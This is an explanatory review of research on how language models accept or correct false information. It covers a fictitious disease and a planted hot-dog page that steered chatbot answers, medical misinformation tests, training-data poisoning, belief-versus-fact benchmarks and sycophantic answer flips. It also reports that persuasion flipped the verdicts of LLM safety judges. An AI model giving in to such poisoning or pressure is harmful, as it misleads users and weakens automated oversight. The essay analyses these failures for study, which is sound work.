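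Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), points to three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and says the editorial staff no longer have confidence in the work's "accuracy or provenance". The authors disagreed with the decision. The notice doesn't explain how the reference to the fictitious disease got into the paper. Osmanovic Thunström suspects more generally that researchers now rely on AI tools without reading what they cite. She also believes that chatbots treated the disease as better established because a peer-reviewed journal had mentioned it. This effect is plausible, but nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison of chatbot answers before and after the Cureus paper.

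The preprint stayed online for almost two years. Its server took it down on 10 April 2026, days after Nature's report, and the replacement page, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), gives the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content". Several AI systems also began giving corrected answers after the report, but by then a search for the name would have returned articles about the hoax.

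The quoted chatbot answers are individual examples from 2024, with no count of how often each system was right. They show that a made-up disease could pass every filter between a blog and a medical answer, including two human ones, but not how often this happens.

### The hot-dog championship

Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, ran a faster test in February 2026. He had received a tip that an article on a personal website could be enough to change what chatbots tell other people, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. So he wrote a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his own site, which gets little traffic. It claimed that competitive hot-dog eating is popular among technology journalists, cited a South Dakota championship that never took place, and ranked Germain first. This took him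 20 minutes, according to the headline of his article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*.

Within a day, Google's Gemini app, the AI Overviews in Google Search and ChatGPT were repeating the claims. Claude did not treat them as true, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. Some answers included a note that the page might be a joke. Germain then added the words "this is not satire", and the chatbots seemed to take the page more seriously. The addition should not have made the page more credible, because anyone writing a false page can include such a sentence.

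Schneier (2026) discusses the episode in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a title that suggests the first route, through training data. Futurism more accurately describes it as a trick that exploits web search on subjects missing from the training data.

The test doesn't show that chatbots are bad at choosing between good and bad sources, because no other page on the subject existed. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's record of searches for the subject is a flat line, which makes it easy to dominate. Somebody who typed the same question into an ordinary search engine would have found the same page. The test also doesn't show that one page could outweigh a hundred sound ones on a widely covered subject, and the order in which chatbots suggested eye diseases to Osmanovic Thunström is a reason to doubt that it could.

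The objection is weaker as a defence of the answers themselves. A person who clicks on the page sees a personal website whose owner has ranked himself first at an unlikely sport. The chatbot's answer omits that context or reduces it to a link, and states the claim in the same tone as everything else. Even without a second source, the chatbot could have given a better answer, such as "The only page I found is by the man it ranks first." Claude's result suggests that a chatbot at the time could avoid being misled by the page, although it doesn't show whether Claude judged the page unreliable or never retrieved it.

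Subjects with little written about them aren't rare. A new product, a small company or a little-known person may have only one or two pages, often written by somebody with an interest in the answer. People might particularly want a chatbot's help in these cases, since they can't easily find a second opinion.

On 25 February, an anonymous reader of Schneier's blog posted a reply from Grok, xAI's chatbot, that described the article as deliberately fake and the championship as nonexistent, though it still opened by calling Germain the reigning and "self-proclaimed" champion. This single unverified reply is weak evidence that models have become better judges of sources. Germain had already published his account, so Grok could find the correction in the same way that the other chatbots had found the falsehood. As with bixonimania, a corrected answer may mean only that somebody has written a new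 page. A fair test needs a falsehood that nobody has exposed yet.

### False advice in clinical notes

Stories like these can't separate the effect of a document's source from that of its content. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) came closer in a study for The Lancet Digital Health, which *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* summarises in some detail. They tested 20 language models with more than 3.4 million prompts. (The announcement by the lead authors' institution, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions only nine models and over a million prompts.) The material came in three sets:

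- Real hospital discharge notes, to each of which two physicians had added one false recommendation.
- 140 pieces of health misinformation from public forums, which physicians had selected from more than 760 posts.
- 300 short patient scenarios that physicians had written and checked.

A neutral prompt asked the model to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated, and a model "accepted" a false claim if it failed to flag it. Models accepted the false claim in nearly a third of the neutral prompts overall, but in close to half of those with discharge notes. Particle News' *Lancet Study Finds Popular Chatbots Endorse Harmful Medical Myths When Phrased Clinically* gives rates of about 46% for the discharge notes and 9% for the forum posts, though it is an aggregator's summary and so a weak source for exact numbers.

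The notes and the forum posts contained different claims, so comparing them doesn't quite support Eyal Klang's statement to Mount Sinai that, for these models, a claim's correctness matters less than how it is written. Klang, one of the senior researchers, went further than the headline of Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). The posts repeated well-known rumours, such as that rectal garlic boosts immunity, and the models' training data probably included refutations of many of them. The physicians' additions to the notes were new and often mild. One told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Another told patients to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate it, an error a model could easily miss in any style of writing.

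The patient scenarios also suggest that a clinical style is not enough to make models accept a false claim. Physicians wrote these scenarios too, but the models accepted few of the false claims in them. A false line may be harder to spot in a long, otherwise genuine hospital note than in a short scenario.

Another part of the experiment gives better evidence about credibility. The researchers kept each claim the same and changed the argument around it, using ten kinds of fallacy. An appeal to authority, for example, supports a claim by invoking an expert, and an appeal to popularity says that most people believe it. Across all the material, the appeal to popularity cut acceptance from nearly a third to about an eighth. The appeal to authority raised acceptance, as did the slippery-slope argument, which warns that one step will lead to a disaster.

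It is reasonable to give weight to an expert's view, but this expert existed only in the prompt, where anyone can invent one. Acceptance of popular claims may have dropped because "everybody knows" often introduces a rumour, including in training text. However, these prompts also asked the models to look for fallacies, which may have lowered acceptance in general. That makes the rise in acceptance under the appeal to authority more striking, though on the forum posts neither that appeal nor the slippery slope made a material difference.

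Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of them on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. There were exceptions in both directions, and one model with an apparently excellent score had declined to answer in the required format. GPT-4o was the least susceptible, according to a commentary from the University of Nebraska Medical Center, and models trained for medicine did worse than general ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current systems may well accept fewer false claims than any model in the study.

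### Terms that don't exist

An earlier Mount Sinai study, published in Communications Medicine in August 2025, used a more direct method. ScienceBlog's *AI Chatbots Often Spread Medical Falsehoods, Study Finds* (2025) describes 300 patient cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a test, symptom or condition that doesn't exist. The researchers gave the cases to six language models and counted how often a model repeated or elaborated on the invented detail. Without any safeguard, this happened in up to 83% of cases (Medical Economics, 2025).

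The researchers then added one sentence to the start of the prompt, warning that some of the information might be inaccurate (summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds*). Errors fell by nearly half, according to ScienceBlog. This suggests that the models had some ability to recognise the invented details but didn't use it by default. The warning is far from a solution, since half of an 83% error rate is still more than 40%.

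The invented detail was in the question itself, so the study partly measured how models treat a user's false claims. A doctor who asks about a patient's test result implies that the test exists, and an assistant trained to be helpful tends to go along with that. A model might handle the same invented test differently if it appeared in a retrieved article.

A more serious gap is that every case contained a made-up detail, as in the German test with made-up species names, so a model could score well by questioning every unfamiliar term. In a hospital, that model would keep questioning rare but real medical tests. The Lancet study has the same weakness, because all of its cases included a false claim.

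Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models a more mixed set of 100 questions about orthodontics, which three outside orthodontists had checked. Forty-five of the questions named something that doesn't exist, so any substantive elaboration on it counts as unsupported. Allaf and Ozcan also object to counting every invention equally, because a made-up treatment protocol could change a patient's care, while a made-up reference wastes a clinician's time. Two models with the same error rate can therefore pose different risks.

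### How little false text it takes

These experiments gave the model the falsehood in its input, whereas Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to training data and measured what the trained models wrote. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the work, reports that replacing 0.001% of the data raised harmful completions by 4.8%. NYU Langone, an academic medical centre in New York, also reports a significantly greater risk of medical harm at that level.

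In a training set of a trillion tokens, one part in 100,000 is still 10 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels. The effect was also modest, and the researchers measured it with prompts designed to draw out harmful statements, so ordinary users might see less of it.

The models' scores on standard benchmarks didn't change. This is probably the more worrying result, because developers use them to decide whether to release a model. A model can get worse on one narrow subject while its average score stays the same.

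The share of the whole training set may also be the wrong measure, because a handful of pages can be most of what exists on a subject with little text. Two blog posts and two short preprints make up far less than 0.001% of the web, but for a while they were practically everything written about bixonimania.

### Labels, corroboration and instructions to doubt

One remedy is to label sources, so that a model can distinguish a government report from a blog. In the bixonimania case, the preprint carried a notice that it had not been peer-reviewed and a disclaimer from the publisher, but the chatbots still presented its contents as medical knowledge. The label on the Cureus paper was worse than none, because it presented a false statement as peer-reviewed. A retraction should correct that, but the notice has its own title and identifier, so a system may retrieve the paper without the notice. Labels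 are useful when someone other than the author issues them and keeps them up to date. Neither "This is not satire" nor an expert invented in the prompt meets the first condition.

Another remedy is to require more than one source before stating a claim as fact. Whether this works depends on independence, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a certain kind of source is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One such source multiplies the odds by 4:

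$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 = \frac{4}{9}, \quad \text{a probability of about } 31\%$$

Three independent sources multiply them by 4 three times:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4^3 = \frac{64}{9}, \quad \text{a probability of about } 88\%$$

Three copies of one source multiply the odds by 4 only once, because the second and third copies would exist whether or not the claim was true. The probability therefore stays at 31%. A system that counts pages will put it at 88%, the same as for three independent sources.

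A rule requiring at least two sites would have excluded the hot-dog page on its first day, but not bixonimania, because the disease appeared on a blogging site, on a preprint server and eventually in a journal, all tracing back to one team in Gothenburg. The rule would also exclude many true facts that appear on only one site, such as a village museum's opening hours. For these, it is more useful to give the answer and tell the reader that it comes from a single, named source than to withhold it.

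Instructions to doubt have the clearest evidence of success, since the one-sentence warning reduced errors about invented terms. They are also easy to add to any system prompt. But a general warning doesn't identify which detail is wrong. It makes the model less likely to accept claims, much as a higher confidence threshold makes a model decline more questions. Measuring how many true claims the model rejects as a result requires test cases that contain only true details.

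Checking claims against outside knowledge avoids that problem. Alber and colleagues built a filter that compares a model's medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful statements, with an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score combines this share with precision, the share of warnings that are justified, so the two figures imply a precision of about 80%. Roughly one warning in five was therefore a false alarm, and that proportion would be higher where false statements are rarer than in the test. The filter has an advantage over judging by labels or tone, because writing a false page more confidently doesn't change the database. Bixonimania would presumably have failed the check because no such database lists it, but a real disease first described a month earlier would have failed for the same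 reason.

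## How wording changes whether a model corrects a falsehood

A falsehood can also come from the user's own question. In November 2025, Krastev and colleagues measured how much the wording of a request affects whether the model corrects the falsehood in it. Their 320 prompts covered ten domains of misinformation and varied in how open-minded the user sounded, what the user wanted the reply for, who the user claimed to be, and how complex the prompt was. In an invented example, the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains might come from a curious pupil who asks if it's true, a neurologist who treats it as settled, or a writer who wants a story based on it.

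Four leading models each replied twice to every prompt, giving 2,560 replies in total. The researchers coded the replies for how strongly they corrected the falsehood and what strategies they used. The models were less likely to correct the falsehood, and used less effective strategies, when the user had a creative purpose, claimed to be an expert, or framed the question in a closed-minded way. The models also differed a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 74% lower odds of a strong correction than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

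### What 74% lower odds means

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 80% means odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Odds that are 74% lower are 0.26 times as large. If Claude strongly corrected 80% of the falsehoods, Gemini's odds would be 4 × 0.26 = 1.04, which is a probability of 51%. The same ratio gives different gaps at other starting points:

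| Claude's rate (invented) | Claude's odds | Gemini's odds | Gemini's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 4.94 | 83% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.04 | 51% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.26 | 21% |

Gemini corrects about an eighth fewer falsehoods in the first row, and the reduction is not 74% in any row. The gap is still large in the other two rows, but both models date from 2025 and their developers have since replaced them.

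### Requests that may not call for correction

A novelist who asks for a scene with a conspiracy theorist doesn't want the model to interrupt the dialogue with a fact-check. So when models correct falsehoods less often in creative requests, the uncorrected replies include both real failures and replies that did what the user reasonably wanted. The two are hard to separate without reading the stories.

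This objection doesn't apply to the other two effects. A false claim is no less false when a neurologist makes it, and a neurologist may act on it. A model might reasonably correct an expert more briefly, or a stubborn user more gently, but it should still correct both. The objection partly applies to the gap between Gemini and Claude, since some of that gap could come from how each model handles fiction.

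Better evidence comes from ordinary work requests. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 300 false premises. Each premise appeared first in a plain request, then in the same request with added details about the user, the format and what to leave out. When asked to describe the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out that the car didn't reach customers until 2012. When the user wanted the text for a literature review, in formal prose and covering only what the request outlined, the model presented a 2008 debut as fact.

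The headline result is that models failed on 19% to 90% of the premises they had corrected in the plain request. But each premise had up to ten versions with added details, and one failure was enough to count. A model that failed 20% of the time, independently on each version, would fail at least once in ten tries 89% of the time. A separate test, which measured how often models accepted the falsehood outright when a request combined all the added details, gives a better idea of a typical reply:

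| Model | Accepted in plain request | Accepted with all details | Failed at least once in up to ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.3% | 60.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 58.3% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.0% | 50.0% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.7% | 30.0% | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 31.0% |

GPT-5.1 has the second-best figure in the second-to-last column but the worst in the last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the best figure in both, which fits the earlier comparison with Gemini.

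A version of the fiction objection applies here, because some of the added details were instructions to leave out disclaimers, and a user who gives that instruction has arguably declined to be corrected. But setting a length limit alone raised outright acceptance by 8.9 percentage points on average across six models. Lack of space doesn't explain this, because in a related test Gemini accepted 29% of the falsehoods with a limit of 50 words and 40% with a limit of 3,000, but only 15% with no limit. A word count may make the request look more like a writing task than a question.

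Details about the user's identity, expertise or purpose added only 0.4 points on their own. This raises some doubt about the size of the expert effect that Krastev and colleagues found. However, these details described students as well as university teachers, and a measure of outright acceptance would not detect a correction that was only weaker.

Missing knowledge can't explain most of these failures, since the models had corrected the same premises in plain requests. Chen and colleagues also argue that the smaller Qwen3.5-9B registers the error internally even when it doesn't mention it. Its activations at the false claim were nearly identical in both conditions, and it assigned about equally low probabilities to the claim's words. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a language model processes text from left to right, so instructions that come after the claim can't change the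 activations at the claim. The similarity shows that the model encodes the claim the same way both times. Showing that it encodes the claim as false would require a comparison with true claims.

Telling models to check facts helped only a little. It restored corrections in 20.5% of the 134 cases where Qwen3.5-9B had failed to make them, and it didn't help Llama 3.1 8B at all. Pushing Qwen's activations in a direction associated with correction restored corrections in 58.2% of those cases, but it also cut the model's accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 78% to 61%.

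A model can be less likely to correct a falsehood when the question takes it for granted. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the small model Minerva-7B on questions such as how many inhabitants London, capital of France, has. The model made 18 errors when the question presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, compared with one to four under each of the other framings of the same facts. Those framings all ended by asking for the disputed fact, which invited a correction, but users who already know which claim to question need the correction least. With only one model tested and so few errors, the exact ratio means little, but the difference is clear.

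Testing each wording separately can hide cases where a model's answers change with the wording. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right in each of two wordings. It might miss the same questions both times, or it might miss completely different ones, in which case the wording changes its verdict on 20% of the questions. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions whose wording leaned towards one answer, in law, medicine, finance and robotic simulations. High accuracy on each wording didn't guarantee consistent answers across wordings.

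### Believing and knowing

Users often put a falsehood inside a statement about themselves, such as "I believe that the bridge is closed" when the bridge is open. The statement can still be true, because it describes what the user believes. "I know that the bridge is closed" can't be true if the bridge is open, because knowledge requires truth. Philosophers and linguists call verbs like "know" factive.

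When we say that someone knows something, we vouch that it is true. Someone who says "Anna knows the bridge is closed" is also telling the listener not to drive that way. If the bridge turns out to be open, we would naturally say that Anna thought she knew, not that she knew something false. People also use "know" more loosely to report a strong feeling, as in "I just knew we'd lose, and then we won". A belief can also be true without being knowledge, as when someone happens to get the right time from a stopped clock.

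If a user says "I believe that p" and asks "Do I believe that p?", the right answer is yes whether or not p is true. If she instead says "I know that p" and asks "Do I know that p?", the right answer is no when p is false.

### The KaBLE benchmark

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that tests whether models distinguish what is true from what a person believes. It has 13 tasks with 1,000 questions each. One task asks whether a statement is true, and another asks, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" Half of the statements are true and half are false. The first version of the study tested 15 models, which are now out of date. The published version, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (November 2025), tested 24, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek.

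The newest models were more than 90% accurate at telling true statements from false ones, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*. They were much worse at acknowledging that a user held a belief when the belief was false. Particle.news' *Stanford Study Finds Leading AI Models Fail to Distinguish Belief From Fact* reports a drop of 34.3% compared with true beliefs, and 38.6% for models from before May 2024. The aggregator doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative declines, but the difference is small for a model that acknowledges nearly all true beliefs. If it acknowledged 95% of them, a 34.3% drop would leave it acknowledging about 61% of false beliefs if measured in percentage points, or 62% if relative.

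Some accounts of the study got its main result backwards. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* states that the models failed to correct false beliefs, whereas the official release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), says they failed to acknowledge them. A model loses the point on this task when it treats the question as a request for correction, though the same behaviour would have earned a good score in the framing experiment.

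In conversation, a model could acknowledge a false belief and correct it by replying, "Yes, you believe that, but it isn't true." KaBLE doesn't allow this reply because its only options are yes, no and undeterminable. Acknowledging the belief still matters in practice. For example, a doctor who dictates what a patient believes about an illness needs an accurate record of the belief, including its mistakes.

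### Eighteen ways to state a belief

Nguyen and Salim replied in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (August 2026) that much of this failure comes from models answering the wrong question. They gave ten open-weight models the KaBLE task on the user's own beliefs, replacing "believe" with 18 different expressions. With "believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when the underlying claim was true than when it was false. The gap was 49 points with "am certain" and 50 with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", the models did 14 points better on false claims.

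The result for "vaguely remember" is less damaging than it looks. Linguists usually class "remember that" as factive, like "know", so a user arguably can't remember that something happened if it didn't, but the test still marks "no" as wrong. "Am certain" isn't factive, and its gap is almost as large.

The five largest models were at least 73% accurate when users said they were between 0% and 80% confident. When users said they were 100% confident, accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points on false claims but hardly changed on true ones. Absolute confidence in a falsehood may prompt the models to check it.

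The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. An LLM judge classed about 43% of a sample of 9,000 reasoning texts as mainly fact-checking. On false claims, the models answered correctly 25% of the time in these cases, compared with 76% in the rest. In one case, the user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B correctly noted that the pope was Urban II and the rule was Muslim, but then wrongly answered "no" when asked whether the user supposed this.

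To test whether the fact-checking caused the errors, the researchers added an instruction that required it, allowed it or forbade it. These are the average accuracies on false claims:

| Expression | No instruction | Required | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
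| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

A one-sentence instruction shouldn't help much if a model can't tell belief from fact, but it should fix the problem if the model has misread the question. Its effect therefore gives a rough way to separate the two causes. For the four verbs in the first row, forbidding fact-checking cut the error rate on false claims from 51.7% to 19.3%. Accuracy on true claims also rose, from 86.2% to 94.5%, so the gap in accuracy between true and false claims shrank from 37.9 points to 13.8. By either measure, a little under two-thirds of the failure seems to come from misreading the question.

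For "believe" alone, the verb in the original benchmark, errors fell from roughly 38% to 7%, a drop of about four-fifths. Four of the ten models then confirmed every false belief. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B went from confirming 33% of them to 96%, which is hard to explain if it could not tell a belief from a fact. The smallest Llama reached only 66%, but it had confirmed just 41% of the true beliefs at the start, so it was struggling with the task in general.

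On these figures, confusion of belief with fact could explain at most the remaining third, and some of that may come from models that ignored the instruction. But this estimate could also be too low, because the right answer in this task is always "yes", so an instruction that merely made models more agreeable would also raise their scores. Nguyen and Salim changed the order of the options, which rules out a preference for the first one but not a preference for "yes". They suggest future tests with questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which would help to settle this.

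A further experiment addresses that worry, though only for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers weakened the attention the model gives to the claim while it writes its answer. Its accuracy at confirming beliefs rose from 74% to 82%, while its accuracy at judging whether the same claims were true fell by only about one point. A general bias towards "yes" would have lowered the second score much more. The other nine models showed little or no benefit.

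Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed commercial models or multi-turn conversations. They also warn that an instruction against fact-checking could suppress corrections that users need. A note-taking assistant given this instruction would record a patient's false belief accurately, but it might also say nothing when the patient asked how much of a made-up medicine to take.

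## Whether a judgement survives being challenged

When a user doubts a model's answer, changing it is sometimes the right response. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia and switches to Canberra when the user asks "Are you sure?", the change is called a corrective flip. A switch from Canberra to Sydney is a corrupting flip. *Certainty robustness* (2026) describes the ideal model as one that keeps its right answers under such questioning and changes only the wrong ones.

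A test that counts only how often answers change can't tell the two kinds of flip apart, and accuracy before and after doesn't fully separate them either. Let a be the share of answers that were right before the challenge, r the share of those that the model abandons, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,c - a\,r$$

Suppose a model starts with 80% of its answers right and, when challenged, corrects 30% of the wrong ones and abandons 10% of the right ones. Its accuracy falls by two percentage points (0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.02), because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. A model that never changes its answers avoids this loss but also fixes none of its mistakes.

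*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separately measures how often a model gives up a right answer when the user pushes back without new information, and how often it corrects a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence. Training that lowers the first rate can also lower the second.

### The "Are you sure?" experiments

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, gave ten models seven classification tasks and challenged their answers in 67,640 conversations. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. The average loss ranged from 1.3 points for Cohere's Command-XL to 35.1 for Claude 1.3, though *Jagged Judges* gives a narrower range of 5–25%. A plain "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23.

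When challenged, all ten models changed their wrong answers more readily than their right ones. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But about 88 of every 100 answers were right to begin with, so out of every 100 it changed about nine right answers and fewer than four wrong ones. These models are long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to any accurate model.

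A common explanation for why models abandon a judgement when challenged is sycophancy, the tendency to seek a user's approval at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged. The researchers suspected that sycophancy came from reinforcement learning with a preference model, which scores replies by predicting what people would choose.

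"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies for 23 features, then measured which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors, but truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Other results were mixed. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and choosing the replies that its preference model scored highest reduced two forms of sycophancy.

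*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the explanation using three collections of preference data. The replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Part of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a preference for correct agreement.

Laban and colleagues suggest another cause. If users in the training text mostly challenge an assistant when it is wrong, a model may learn to treat any challenge as a sign of error. They trained Mistral-7B on artificial conversations in which the challenged answer was wrong only half the time, mixed with ordinary instructions. The accuracy it lost when challenged fell from 9.5 points to 3.8. This fits their explanation, but such training might help even if the cause is something else.

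### Meta's test of LLM judges

Developers usually check LLM judges only for accuracy. *Jagged Judges* tested whether their verdicts hold. It used nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. The judges decided whether replies were safe, whether texts were toxic or machine-written, and whether replies to political questions hedged or refused. Each kind of judgement had a two-way version, such as safe or unsafe, and a version on a scale from 1 to 5, which made 14 tasks. The test worked like this:

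1. The judge gives a baseline verdict, with random variation turned down as far as the model allows.
2. The researchers make changes that carry no information. They repeat the prompt, add a random string that the judge should ignore, and swap the order of two opposing arguments.
3. They challenge the baseline verdict once, with mild doubt, a counterargument, an invented expert or three invented reviewers who all disagree.
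4. They continue for ten turns, either repeating one challenge, mixing the four, or letting another model write each new challenge after reading the conversation so far.
5. GPT-5 reads the judge's replies and records its current verdict.

On the five-point scale, only a move of at least two places counts as a flip. Meaningless changes altered 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Real challenges altered many more:

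| Challenge | Two-way, turn 1 | Two-way, turn 10 | Five-point, turn 1 | Five-point, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Invented expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Three invented reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Mixture of the four | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

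The paper's headline figures are higher, with 25–71% of verdicts changed under scripted pushback and 62–91% against an adaptive persuader. These ranges are across tasks, not models. The first range matches the results for the three invented reviewers on two-way verdicts, but milder challenges changed as few as 2% of verdicts on one task. The second appears to count a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded, so it exceeds the table's averages. A typical persuader changed about half the verdicts.

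Under pressure, judges tended to become stricter when giving two-way verdicts and more lenient when using a five-point scale. When they decided whether political replies hedged, about 88% of changed two-way verdicts moved towards "hedged", compared with 28% of changed five-point verdicts. If a company let users appeal against an automated judge's decisions, its choice of scale could therefore make moderation stricter or more lenient.

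### Counting the flips

*Jagged Judges* illustrates its measures with five hypothetical replies:

| Reply | Truth | Baseline | After three reviewers disagree | After ten adaptive turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 2 | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

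The judge starts with three of five verdicts right. The reviewers get it to change four, a flip rate of 80%. Two of these flips are corrupting (replies 1 and 2) and two are corrective (replies 3 and 5), so accuracy stays at 60%. The adaptive persuader gets it to change all five, and three of those flips are corrupting, so accuracy falls to 40%.

In the real data, 56–63% of flips under scripted pressure were corrupting (right to wrong) and 37–44% were corrective (wrong to right). Against the adaptive persuader, 70% were corrupting and 30% corrective. On a two-way scale, accuracy falls whenever more than half of the flips are corrupting, so the pressure did harm on average. Corrective flips significantly outnumbered corrupting ones in only three of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge. The paper concludes that accuracy fell in the other 57, but finding no significant excess of corrective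 flips is not enough to show this.

These shares don't show that the judges were bad at choosing which verdicts to change, because a judge that flips two-way verdicts at random will have a corrupting share equal to its original accuracy, as in the last column of the example, where every verdict flipped. If a judge was right 60% of the time, random flipping would produce a corrupting share of 60%. If it was right 80% of the time, the same share means that its wrong verdicts were about 2.7 times as likely to change as its right ones. Whether the shares support the paper's suggestion that sycophancy overpowers accurate reassessment therefore depends on the judges' original accuracy.

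Most of the challenges also contained a model-written argument for the opposite verdict. Some of these arguments may have been good, and changing a verdict because of a good argument isn't sycophancy.

### Predicting which verdicts will change

Among the predictors that needed little compute, agreement among the judges before any challenge best predicted whether their verdicts would change. If the nine split five to four on an item, their verdicts were more likely to change than if all nine agreed. The rank correlation between the size of the majority and the flip rate averaged 0.59 in absolute value. The correlation reached 0.42 for a single judge's consistency over repeated prompts and 0.37 for its consistency when the arguments changed places. A developer could use the size of the majority to decide which items to send to a person, though it leaves much of the variation in flip rates unexplained.

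Some of the instability comes from the items being judged. On one set of safety questions, the three invented reviewers changed 27% of binary verdicts where human raters had been unanimous and 37% where the raters had split. The study didn't put human judges under the same pressure, so it can't show whether people would change their verdicts less often.

The researchers had chosen items on which judges were likely to be unsure. They repeated only one task, a safety task, with randomly chosen items. Flip rates under scripted pressure were then 5 to 13 points lower, while the rate against adaptive persuaders hardly changed.

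Comparisons between companies are weak evidence, because the models ran with different settings. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran without reasoning, while both Gemini models and one of the two Grok models used it. The three models with reasoning kept 79–81% of their verdicts on average under pressure, and the other six kept 42–70%. Grok 4.1 kept 81% with reasoning and 65% without. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) likewise found that written reasoning gives more protection to answers that were right at the start.

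The three reasoning judges were also the least consistent under meaningless changes. Claude 4.6 Opus showed the reverse pattern, changing only 2% of its verdicts under meaningless changes but 44% under sustained pressure.

### The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test

Baxi's test challenges a model with an invented fact instead of a direct objection. The model receives a text on a concept such as natural selection, with none, some or all of the text removed. GPT-5.1, acting as interviewer, asks for the main idea, an example and a checkable detail. In the fourth turn, it mentions an invented expert and asks the model to assess the expert's view. It follows up in the fifth.

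Across the nine models, accuracy on the fourth turn, where the invention appears, has a correlation of −0.82 with the robustness score. Higher numbers are better on both measures, so models that handled the invention more accurately tended to get lower robustness scores. Baxi concludes the opposite, that rejecting the invention strongly predicts overall robustness. Accuracy on each of the other four turns also correlates negatively with the score.

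The way the score is built helps explain this:

$$\text{score} = \frac{H \times R}{F + (1 - S)}$$

H is the largest share of the text that the interviewer can remove while the model's accuracy stays at 0.70 or above, and R is the model's average coherence across text lengths. F is accuracy among replies with low coherence, and because it is in the denominator, higher accuracy on those replies lowers the score. S is coherence among replies with at least some accuracy. GPT-5 has an H of 1, an R of 0.690, an F of 0.982 and an S of 0.690, which gives it a score of 0.534. If its F fell to o4-mini's 0.831, its score would rise to 0.605 and cross the paper's threshold for a "robust" model.

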